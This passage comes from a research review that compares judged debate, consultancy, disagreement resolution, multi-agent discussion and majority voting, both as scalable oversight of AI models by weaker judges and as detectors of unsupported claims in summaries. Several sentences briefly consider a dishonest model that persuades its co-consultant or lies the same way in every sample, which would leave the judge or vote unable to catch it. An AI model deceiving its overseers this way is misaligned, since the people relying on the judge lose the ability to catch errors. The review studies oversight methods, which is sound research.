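| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Macro-F1 with debate was nearly the same in all four cases, so the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic. The smaller judge with a critic slightly outperformed the larger judge in consultancy, which is encouraging for oversight by weaker judges.

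The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test of the answer. This seems to have made the smaller judge too suspicious. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a working program handled its data, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. Elasky and colleagues therefore consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not rerun the puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be overestimated. Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 in every format, though, partly because more of its verdicts were malformed.

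Kenton and colleagues' results with older models fit the same pattern. On questions without a hidden text, debate helped only a judge of middling ability.

### Are rebuttals worth the cost?

To test whether rebuttals help, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the proposer's answer and the critic's opening assessment, but not the later speeches.

In the three pairs that gained from debate, leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. The shorter format cost between a quarter and a half as much as full debate, excluding the cost of producing the answer. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

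In one puzzle, a rebuttal failed to settle a simple disagreement. A Claude critic worked out the correct grid, which matched the proposer's, but misread one of the proposer's 6s as a 7 and objected. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. The rules did not allow the critic to change its position, so it could not have withdrawn the objection even if it had noticed the error.

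Rebuttals may matter more when the proposer is optimised to win the judge's approval, as it would be in training. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* tests this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and weaker models as judges. The researchers generated 50 answers to each of 28 questions and favoured those the judge rated highest. On programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, the favoured answers were correct more often when the judge also read the proposer's rebuttal of the criticism. On formal mathematical proofs, they were correct less often when the judge read the rebuttal.

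### Is a critic who may agree still a debater?

On LessWrong, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra machinery around it, rather than adversarial debate. He argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial kind. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they planned to train models with both adversarial and cooperative debate. In their cooperative version, the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagreed. They would get nothing for agreeing on a right answer, and both would lose reward for agreeing on a wrong one.

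The objection limits what these experiments can show about the original theory of debate. That theory relies on an opponent who always gains by exposing an error. A critic who is free to agree may miss the error and endorse the answer, which happened in 7% to 20% of these debates. But a critic who must always object will also attack correct answers, which led judges in Kenton and colleagues' open debates to reject more of them. The critics who were free to agree attacked correct answers in only 1% to 2% of the puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates.

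The same researcher worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves half of all answers at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, but one that approves 90% at random gets only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, so it could score lower than debate even if judges were no worse at telling right from wrong.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the point, recalculated the results and found that macro-F1 had not created the effect. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the difference in approval rates would explain only about 1 of the 14 points. Balanced accuracy, which does not have this problem, rose by 14.3 points for that pair, 14.0 for the Gemini pair and 13.1 for the Claude pair. The other two pairs still showed no significant change.

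Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge in every pair came from the same family of models and might overlook the same errors. The researchers thought this was likely and said they would test pairs from different families.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Debate leaves the final decision to the judge, even when the debaters understand the question better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the models first try to settle the question themselves. Two consultants start with different answers, one of which is right. In each round, they identify the crux, which is the premise or step they disagree about, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and decides.

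Jiang and colleagues prove three theorems about this protocol, under the following assumptions:

- More capable models answer more questions correctly, and at least one consultant is more capable than the judge.
- The judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. If they still disagree, it nearly always picks one of their two answers.
- The less capable the judge is, the closer its choice between two disputed answers comes to a coin toss.
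- The consultants follow their instructions and reason sincerely.

Under the first theorem, consultants are guaranteed to help only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. The proof uses two consultants who are each right half the time and always settle on the first one's answer. A judge who accepts that answer will also be right about half the time, even if it would have done better alone. The theorem does not guarantee that more capable consultants will help, nor does it rule out a benefit from equally capable ones. A critic of the same size did raise the Qwen3.5-122B judge's score by 3.3 points under the original instructions.

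According to the second theorem, the judge's ability matters little if the consultants usually reach agreement. The judge's accuracy is approximately

(1 − ε₁) × P(both end up right) + (1 − ε₂) × q × P(they still disagree),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the small chances that the judge ignores an agreed answer or rejects both disputed ones, and q is its chance of choosing correctly between the disputed ones. If the consultants still disagree in 4% of cases, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds only 2 points.

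By the third theorem, cooperation beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. In a debate the models never agree, so a very weak judge is right about half the time. The proof for cooperation uses β, the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A consultant choosing between two answers should be at least 50% confident in its choice, so the squared difference is at least 0.25 whenever it is wrong. This means it is wrong at most 4β of the time. The chance that either of two consultants is wrong is then at most 8β, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time.

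This argument works only if β measures confidence in the answer the consultant gives. The paper's formal definition instead uses confidence in the true answer, under which a consultant who was certain of a false answer would get a perfect score. Even if β did measure confidence in the given answer, the theorem would guarantee that cooperation beats a coin toss only if 1 − 8β exceeded 0.5, which requires a β below 0.0625. In the experiments, the researchers counted "high" confidence as 75%, so even a consultant who was always right and always highly confident would have a β of exactly 0.0625. The theorem therefore cannot explain the experimental results.

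The assumption that a very weak judge can still only guess after a debate is also disputable. Debate is supposed to work because recognising a refutation can be easier than solving the problem. In Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 25% of one set of GPQA questions without help and 64% after a debate, although after the debate it had to choose between only two answers, which is easier than choosing among all the options.

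The experiments used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two consultants was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
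| Always the better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. In a second run, with questions balanced so that each consultant was right about half the time at the start, it beat debate in 11 of 12. But when the consultants were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse than letting them argue separately, and much worse than always accepting Claude's first answer. Its advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With these consultants, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each set of questions, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

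The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore wrong answers that both consultants had settled on. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both debate and disagreement resolution. But if a dishonest consultant persuades the other one in disagreement resolution, the judge sees no objection, whereas the opponent in an assigned debate has to keep objecting.

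## Does debate beat majority voting for the same number of model calls?

Disagreement resolution leaves the judge little to decide, and multi-agent discussion has no judge. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After a few rounds, a program picks the most common answer. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", and most direct comparisons between debate and self-consistency test this method rather than judged debate.

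These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about oversight by a weaker judge. In a discussion, all the agents see the same material, and no agent has to defend an answer it would not have given. If discussion fails to beat voting, copies of a model gain little from reading each other's reasoning, but a judge who has not read the clinical trial report could still gain a lot from a debate between two models that have. Voting also does not protect against a model that gives false answers on purpose, because every sample may contain the same lie.

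### Counting the calls

A debate in which three agents answer a question and then revise their answers twice takes nine model calls. The fair comparison is therefore with a majority vote among nine independent samples. If we compared the debate with a vote among only three, we would attribute any benefit of the six extra calls to the discussion.

An early result in favour of discussion relied on that kind of comparison. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whereas the original experiment used 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

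| Calls | Discussion among three agents | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Discussion beat a vote among three samples but lost to votes that used the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues concluded that discussion is another way of finding a consistent answer, in which the models do the voting instead of a program.

### Voting accounts for most of the gain

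*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting more broadly, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, completing everyday descriptions, and judging which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. Five agents discussed each question for two, three or five rounds. In some set-ups every agent read all the others' answers, in some it read only a few, and in some a central agent combined the answers. The vote used only the five agents' first answers, so it took at most half as many calls as the debate.

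| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine discussion set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote among five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and the discussions between 43% and 84%. On the other six benchmarks, the best discussion set-up averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead without the arithmetic questions. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the two methods were usually within a point of each other.

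The way a program extracts final answers can change whether discussion or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from an earlier study of discussion, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K with discussion and 67.0% with voting. When they told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the earlier evidence for discussion may therefore have come from programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

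### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent holds points for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. Suppose each of five agents has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. After all five have answered, each agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. On average, three of the five are right, so each agent ends up with 9 points out of 15 for the right answer, which is still 60%. That share rises if four or five agents are right and falls if two or fewer are, but these changes cancel out on average.

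In general, if an agent holds A points, a share p of them for the right answer, and reads N answers, its expected new share is

(pA + Np) / (A + N) = p.

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The proof requires that each agent's chance of being right equal the average among the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition.

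The result depends on the assumption that agents only count answers. In the trial example, an agent that quotes the sentence about the high-dose group adds one point for its answer, the same as an agent that overlooked the sentence. Because the theorem assumes that arguments have no effect, it is not evidence that they have none in real discussions.

It also concerns the accuracy of the average agent, not of the final vote. Discussion can make the vote less accurate without making the agents less accurate on average. For example, a majority vote among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time is right 68% of the time. If discussion made all five always give the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

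In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level on most benchmarks. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, and Llama's rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic after one exchange, so the theoretical model is only an approximation.

Choi and colleagues then used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers during discussion. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%, well above the vote's 76.9%. They also tried rules that favoured the majority's answer, which don't need an answer key. These raised the average to at most 76.3%, still slightly below the vote taken before discussion.

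### Three agents against nine votes

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made the most thorough comparison of debate and majority voting at equal numbers of calls. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters on 100 questions per task. The tasks included MMLU, which has exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, which has everyday ones. For each question, they compared a three-round discussion among three agents with a majority vote among nine samples from the same model.

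| Task | One answer | Discussion | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It did not significantly beat nine votes on any task, and it scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. Discussion and voting generated about the same amount of text, but the agents in a discussion had to read each other's answers, so discussion processed 3.4 times as much text in total and took 1.6 times as long.

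On a fifth task, the models wrote biographies of computer scientists, and judge models checked the claims against reference articles. Among the claims that the articles could confirm or contradict, 64.6% were right in the nine independent drafts and 55.6% in the discussions. The comparison suggests that reading other drafts didn't make the writing more accurate. It doesn't test voting, because the first figure pools the claims from all nine drafts, which were never narrowed to one or combined into a single biography.

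Ferreira and colleagues corrected two technical faults that had distorted the comparison. Some discussions grew too long for the models to take in, so agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This made discussion look 1.8 points worse than voting across all the paired comparisons, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers allowed longer texts. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, a limit on answer length cut off some models' reasoning. This hurt the independent samples more than the discussions and made discussion look 3.2 points better. With the proper limit, discussion scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

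Almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten teams of different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%.

Such mixed teams corrected themselves more often than copies of one model did, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, against 42.9%. But a larger vote among the same models also corrects many of these errors. Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion averaged 88.4% accuracy, while a vote among nine samples, three from each model, averaged 89.4%. Discussion clearly won in only one of 20 combinations of team type and task. In that case, teams of four models, with the weakest included twice, beat a vote among 15 samples by 2.8 points on MMLU, which could be chance given so many comparisons.

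Giving copies of one model different personalities lowered accuracy, even when the personalities were nearly identical, so the instruction to play a role seems to have caused the drop.

### Do agents weigh arguments or follow the majority?

An agent may change its answer because it found a better argument, because it saw that it was outnumbered, or because a second chance to answer let it correct itself. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated some of these effects using teams of ten copies of the same model over three rounds. In one condition, the agents read their peers' answers and reasoning. In another, each agent revised its answer alone. In a third, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. All three conditions ended with a vote.

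| Model and task | Discussion | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions from difficult subjects. Discussion never beat revising alone, although the differences for Llama were not significant. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' work on the problem itself. The unrelated reasoning was still coherent arithmetic, so it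 may have reminded the agents of useful methods.

The agents tended to follow the majority. By the researchers' measure, Qwen's agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, but the final vote was right on only 60.7%.

These results apply to small models that saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, starting with peers who claimed high confidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna also didn't test a vote among 30 independent samples, which would have matched the number of answers in a discussion. Their experiment shows that reading peers' reasoning did not improve the agents' second and third attempts, but it does not compare discussion directly with self-consistency.

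### Switching to debate when the votes disagree

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program could take a few votes first and hold a debate only where it is likely to help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this with a format closer to judged debate. Two agents answered, criticised each other and made closing statements before a moderator gave the verdict. The moderator was the same model as the agents, so the study did not test a weaker judge.

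The experiment compared debate with a majority vote among three samples. Both methods could generate up to 960 tokens per question, but debate had the advantage of seven model calls to voting's three. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, debate scored 43.7% and voting 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Ministral 3 8B, debate scored 47.0% and voting 49.0%. The next table shows how often debate corrected a wrong vote or overturned a right one on the 300 MuSiQue questions.

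| The three votes | Llama: corrected / spoiled | Ministral: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 / 18 | 5 / 8 |
| Two agree | 14 / 17 | 8 / 16 |
| All differ | 16 / 2 | 14 / 9 |

Debate corrected more answers than it made wrong only when all three votes differed, mainly because few answers in those cases were right to begin with. Using debate only in those cases scored 1.3 points higher than the better single method for Llama and 1.7 points higher for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

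The rule also missed most of the questions on which debate would have helped. For Llama, 31 of the 47 useful debates came after at least two votes had agreed, and 17 of those came after all three had agreed on a wrong answer, a repeated error that can't be detected by checking whether the votes agree.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) use a different signal, the first agent's confidence. That agent answers alone and consults another only if it gave low probability to part of its answer or split its probability among several possible next words. They report accuracy similar to that of full discussion for about 1.3 times the tokens of a single answer. This takes far fewer tokens than full discussion, but an error that the agent repeats confidently would not trigger a consultation.

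### A result in favour of discussion

Huang and Caragea (2025) report in *MADIAVE* that discussion beat voting when each method used ten calls per product. Agents saw a product's picture and title and chose an attribute from a list, such as a dress's neckline or the shape of a piece of jewellery. On 1,610 products, GPT-4o scored 85.7% with one answer, 86.7% with a vote among ten answers and 87.9% when two agents discussed each product for five rounds.

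The advantage is smaller than it looks. In a more detailed breakdown, the same two agents scored 86.8% after five rounds. The 87.9% matches the score from taking the best round separately for each of the five product categories, which requires the answer key. After two rounds, or four calls, the agents scored 87.4%. That is about 12 more correct products than the vote got with ten calls, but the researchers chose two rounds as the best length after seeing the results.

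Still, discussion did at least as well as voting here with fewer calls. Huang and Caragea suggest that the agents helped each other combine evidence from the picture and the text, for example by checking packaging measurements against the picture. That could make discussion more useful here than on a mathematics problem, where every agent has the same few lines. With two rounds, accuracy fell from 87.4% with two agents to 86.2% with five.

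### What argument would need to add

The case for discussion depends on how often it rescues a right answer that would have lost the vote, and how often it ruins one that would have won. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, write the gain over voting as

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L.

Here V is the share of questions where the initial vote is right, H is the share where the vote is wrong but some agent has the right answer, and M is the share where no agent has it. R is the rate at which discussion recovers a right answer that was outvoted, I is the rate at which it finds a right answer that no agent had, and L is the rate at which it loses a right answer that had won the vote.

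Suppose that in 100 questions, the right answer wins the vote in 70 (V), is outvoted in 20 (H) and is missing in 10 (M). If discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, finds 10% of the missing ones and loses 10% of the winning ones, it gains 8 + 1 − 7 = 2 questions over the vote. If it loses 15% of the winning answers instead, it ends up 1.5 questions behind. Because the vote is already right on most questions, losing a small share of those answers can cancel out much larger percentage gains on the questions it gets wrong.

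A group of different models is more likely to include one with the right answer, but this also helps a vote among those models. Discussion does better only if the agents can recognise a right answer that most of them did not give. In the points model, if three agents give a wrong answer and two give the right one, the argument for the right answer must be worth more than one extra vote, assuming that the agents started with no preference between the answers. Without that ability, using different models can make the results worse. In Huang and Caragea's experiments, stronger models often gave up right answers after discussing them with weaker ones.

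Other researchers have tried to give good arguments more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by the agents' confidence, which helps if confident agents are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise each other's answers. In both analyses the agents do more than count answers, so their average accuracy can rise during the discussion.

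In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary discussion among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. Most of this lead came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which discussion scored 50% and voting 30%. Over the other seven sets, discussion averaged 78.3% and voting 77.5%.

Debate has the most room to improve on voting when an error repeats across samples, since voting cannot correct it. But copies that all overlook the word "only" in the trial report will start out agreeing, and may never return to the sentence. Asking for an objection doesn't solve this by itself. Hu and colleagues took the 127 questions on which Llama's three votes had agreed, asked the model for one reason its answer might be wrong, and let it keep or change the answer. It changed all 127, including 66 that were right. The wording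 of the request may have encouraged this, but an objection raised against every answer cannot show which ones are wrong.

New evidence could separate the sound objections from the rest, but agents that have all read the same text rarely have any to offer.

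## Which method finds more unsupported claims in summaries?

No published study seems to have run self-consistency, consultancy and debate on the same factual-consistency dataset, either with one judge or with judges of different expertise. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and Jiang and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, but both used questions with one right answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests debate and consultancy by having a judge decide whether claims are true, but the judge can't see the sources.

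In the closest study, Koupaee and colleagues compared a form of debate with self-consistency on 1,648 summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. They did not test consultancy.

### Agents that start with opposite verdicts

Their system, MADISSE, lies between multi-agent discussion and judged debate. Four copies of a model read the source document and the summary. The system tells two of them that they have judged the summary faithful and the other two that they have judged it unfaithful, regardless of their actual judgment. In each round, every agent reads the earlier arguments, then gives a verdict and explains it. Agents may change their position. The discussion stops when all four agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, several adjudicators read the final arguments, each in a different random order, and decide by majority vote.

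Koupaee and colleagues had noticed that models often overlook an error when asked whether a summary is faithful, but can explain it when told that the summary is unfaithful. In the clinical trial example, an agent that starts from "unfaithful" has to look for a reason, and may find the sentence saying that pain fell only in the high-dose group. An agent that starts from "faithful" may concede when it reads that sentence, or may defend the summary by pointing out that average pain fell.

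The experiment tests whether arguing makes a model check a text more carefully. It cannot show whether debate helps a weaker judge, because the adjudicators can read the source and are as capable as the agents.

The table gives balanced accuracy with Llama 3 70B. The summaries cover meetings in MeetingBank, media interviews in MediaSum, and news articles in CNN and XSum. The last row uses the majority verdict from three separate MADISSE discussions.

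| Method | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 68.2% | 56.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Self-consistency | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Discussion without assigned verdicts | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| MADISSE | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Three MADISSE discussions | 77.4% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

MADISSE beat self-consistency by 4 to 6 points on every dataset. Without the assigned verdicts, most of this gain disappeared, and on CNN the discussion did worse than self-consistency. That fits the results on other tasks, where copies of one model gained little from reading each other's answers.

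However, the published figures for MADISSE are not quite consistent. The paper reports balanced accuracy of 75.1% on XSum and 66.9% on CNN, but calculating it from the paper's error rates gives 71.9% and 69.6%. The recalculated figures would halve MADISSE's lead over self-consistency on XSum and increase it on CNN.

With GPT-4o mini, MADISSE beat self-consistency, a vote among 40 samples, on three datasets but lost on XSum, by 72.9% to 74.6%. Each discussion took at most 12 agent calls plus the adjudicators, so its wins are unlikely to come from using more calls. Its biggest gain, from 56.4% to 70.8% on CNN, is less useful than it looks, because agreement with the human labels fell. Koupaee and colleagues measured this agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On CNN, alpha was 0.17 with self-consistency and 0.13 with MADISSE.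 Only a tenth of the CNN summaries are unfaithful, so even a moderate rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones.

Tools that are cheaper to run can also outscore debate on some datasets. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, scored 68.1%, 69.5%, 70.0% and 74.3% on the four datasets. It scored well below MADISSE with Llama 3 70B on MeetingBank, slightly below it on XSum and about three points above it on the other two.

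### More errors caught, more false alarms

Balanced accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, and MADISSE made one more often and the other less often. Each cell in the next table gives the share of unfaithful summaries that the method missed, then the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flagged.

| Missed errors / false alarms | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 57% / 5% | 76% / 2% | 74% / 1% | 45% / 17% |
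| Discussion without assigned verdicts | 58% / 4% | 72% / 1% | 79% / 1% | 50% / 10% |
| MADISSE | 27% / 25% | 51% / 16% | 56% / 5% | 25% / 31% |
| Three MADISSE discussions | 33% / 13% | 45% / 14% | 56% / 6% | 26% / 24% |

On MeetingBank, which has 98 unfaithful and 168 faithful summaries, MADISSE caught 30 more of the unfaithful ones than self-consistency did but wrongly flagged 34 more of the faithful ones. Total mistakes rose from 64 to 68. Balanced accuracy still improved because there are fewer unfaithful summaries, so each one counts for more. Taking the majority verdict of three discussions halved the false alarms and reduced total mistakes to 53.

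Llama 3 8B, a small model, shifted even further on MediaSum. When it answered once, it missed 86% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries. After one MADISSE discussion, it missed 45% of errors but wrongly flagged 37% of faithful summaries. With three discussions, its balanced accuracy reached 63.1%, slightly higher than that of the much larger Llama 3 70B with self-consistency.

Koupaee and colleagues suggest that an agent told to find a summary unfaithful will sometimes object for superficial reasons, such as missing context or omitted details. Part of MADISSE's gain may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging summaries. Judges differ considerably in how strict they are. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judged the same assertions, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Designers of detectors also set the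 threshold deliberately. The *HALT-RAG* (2025) detector uses a cut-off of 0.377 for summaries, where a majority vote corresponds to 0.5.

Another experiment by Koupaee and colleagues supports this explanation. On MediaSum, they varied how many agents started from each verdict and ran three simultaneous discussions in each case.

| Agents starting from "faithful" / "unfaithful" | Missed errors | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
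|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 2 | 72% | 4% | 62.2% |
| 2 / 2 | 45% | 14% | 70.6% |
| 2 / 3 | 37% | 23% | 69.8% |

The starting verdicts affected how strict the discussions were. When three of the five agents started from "faithful", the discussions missed as many errors as agents without assigned verdicts had, even though the other two agents were looking for a fault. Those two should have persuaded the others more often if finding a good objection were enough. The agents seem to have given considerable weight to how many of them were on each side.

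MADISSE's agents also received 13 guidelines that the prompt for a single answer did not include. The researchers had developed these using labelled examples. Under one guideline, a summary counts as inconsistent if it adds even a minor detail that the document does not support. But the guidelines are unlikely to explain the whole change, because discussion without assigned verdicts produced about as many false alarms as self-consistency, or fewer.

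### How a minority vote would test this

A program can also make self-consistency stricter by flagging a summary when a minority of samples call it unsupported, instead of following the majority.

Suppose a model calls one unfaithful summary unsupported in 30% of its samples and one faithful summary unsupported in 5%. With ten samples each, if a summary is flagged when at least six samples call it unsupported, the unfaithful one will be flagged only 5% of the time and the faithful one almost never. Lowering the threshold to two raises these rates to 85% and 9%. For summaries like these, balanced accuracy rises from 52% to 88% without any change in the model's judgments.

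A fair test of MADISSE would therefore use one set of labelled summaries to choose how many objections the vote needs to flag an error, so that it raises as many false alarms as the debate (25% on MeetingBank). It would then compare missed errors on a fresh set. If the vote also missed about 27%, the debate's only advantage would be that it is stricter than the majority verdict. If the vote missed many more, the arguments would have helped find errors that counting objections cannot. The question is open because Koupaee and colleagues compared MADISSE only with the majority verdict.

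Debate may keep part of its lead. If a model overlooks the word "only" in all 40 samples, self-consistency will miss the mistake at any threshold, but an agent that has to defend "unfaithful" may reread the sentence.

The closest existing test used a task other than summarization. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected raised that to 30.9%, still less than a third, while approving 95.5% of the good feedback. The researchers needed labelled examples to find that four was the best threshold.

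A method that misses fewer unsupported claims and also raises fewer false alarms has done more than move a threshold. *HalluPeer* (2026) applies this reasoning to a detector of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. Training Qwen3-32B for the task raised the share of hallucinations it caught from 95% to 100% and cut false alarms from 29.5% to 22.1%. MADISSE raised more false alarms than self-consistency on all four datasets, so it doesn't meet this standard on any of them. The threshold may still not explain the whole difference, since a better judge can also be a stricter one. Running three discussions instead of one did reduce both kinds of mistake on MediaSum.

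### Summaries with two correct readings

Some false alarms come from summaries that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a news article about Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, saying that Europe could no longer completely depend on others. The article says she spoke after Donald Trump refused to recommit to the Paris climate deal, and it also mentions Brexit. The summary says she spoke after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit".

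The article supports this if it means that she spoke after two things, Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit itself, but not if it means that Trump had commented on both subjects. A judge who thinks of only one reading will give a confident verdict, and another judge may be just as confident of the opposite.

Professional linguists checked 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank for ambiguity of this kind, and two experts reviewed their answers. They counted 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous. The ambiguity came more often from drawing a conclusion that the source did not state, or from combining things the source kept separate, than from grammar, which was seldom the cause. The linguists often disagreed at first. Their agreement was about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

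Koupaee and colleagues then tried to find the ambiguous sentences automatically.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sampling 41 verdicts and looking for a nearly even split | 52.0% |
| Giving the model a list of types of ambiguity | 59.3% |
| Looking for debates in which no agent changed its verdict | 66.1% |
| Giving the model the list and the debate arguments | 71.4% |

Split votes were hardly better than guessing at identifying ambiguous sentences. A probable reason is that a model tends to read a sentence the same way every time, so its votes agree even when the sentence has a second meaning. Votes can also split for other reasons, such as a source that is hard to follow. In MADISSE, agents start from both verdicts, so some of them have to find the reading that makes their verdict right. The detector can then check whether each side has a sound argument, which a count of verdicts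 cannot show.

A balanced accuracy of 71.4% still leaves many mistakes, and the researchers call the results initial. But the arguments could be useful even when they don't settle whether a summary is faithful. Someone who learns that a sentence in the trial summary could refer to average pain or to every patient's pain can rewrite it, which is better than only labeling it "faithful" or "unfaithful".

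When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, every method agreed better with the human labels, and MADISSE's excess of false alarms shrank. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore disagreements about what a sentence meant.

The labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in two older benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model agreed with the original labels on 86% to 89% of the summaries. Two of the researchers then judged 141 cases in which at least one model had disagreed with the label. In 44 of these, both models had flagged a summary that the benchmark counted as consistent, and the two researchers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44.

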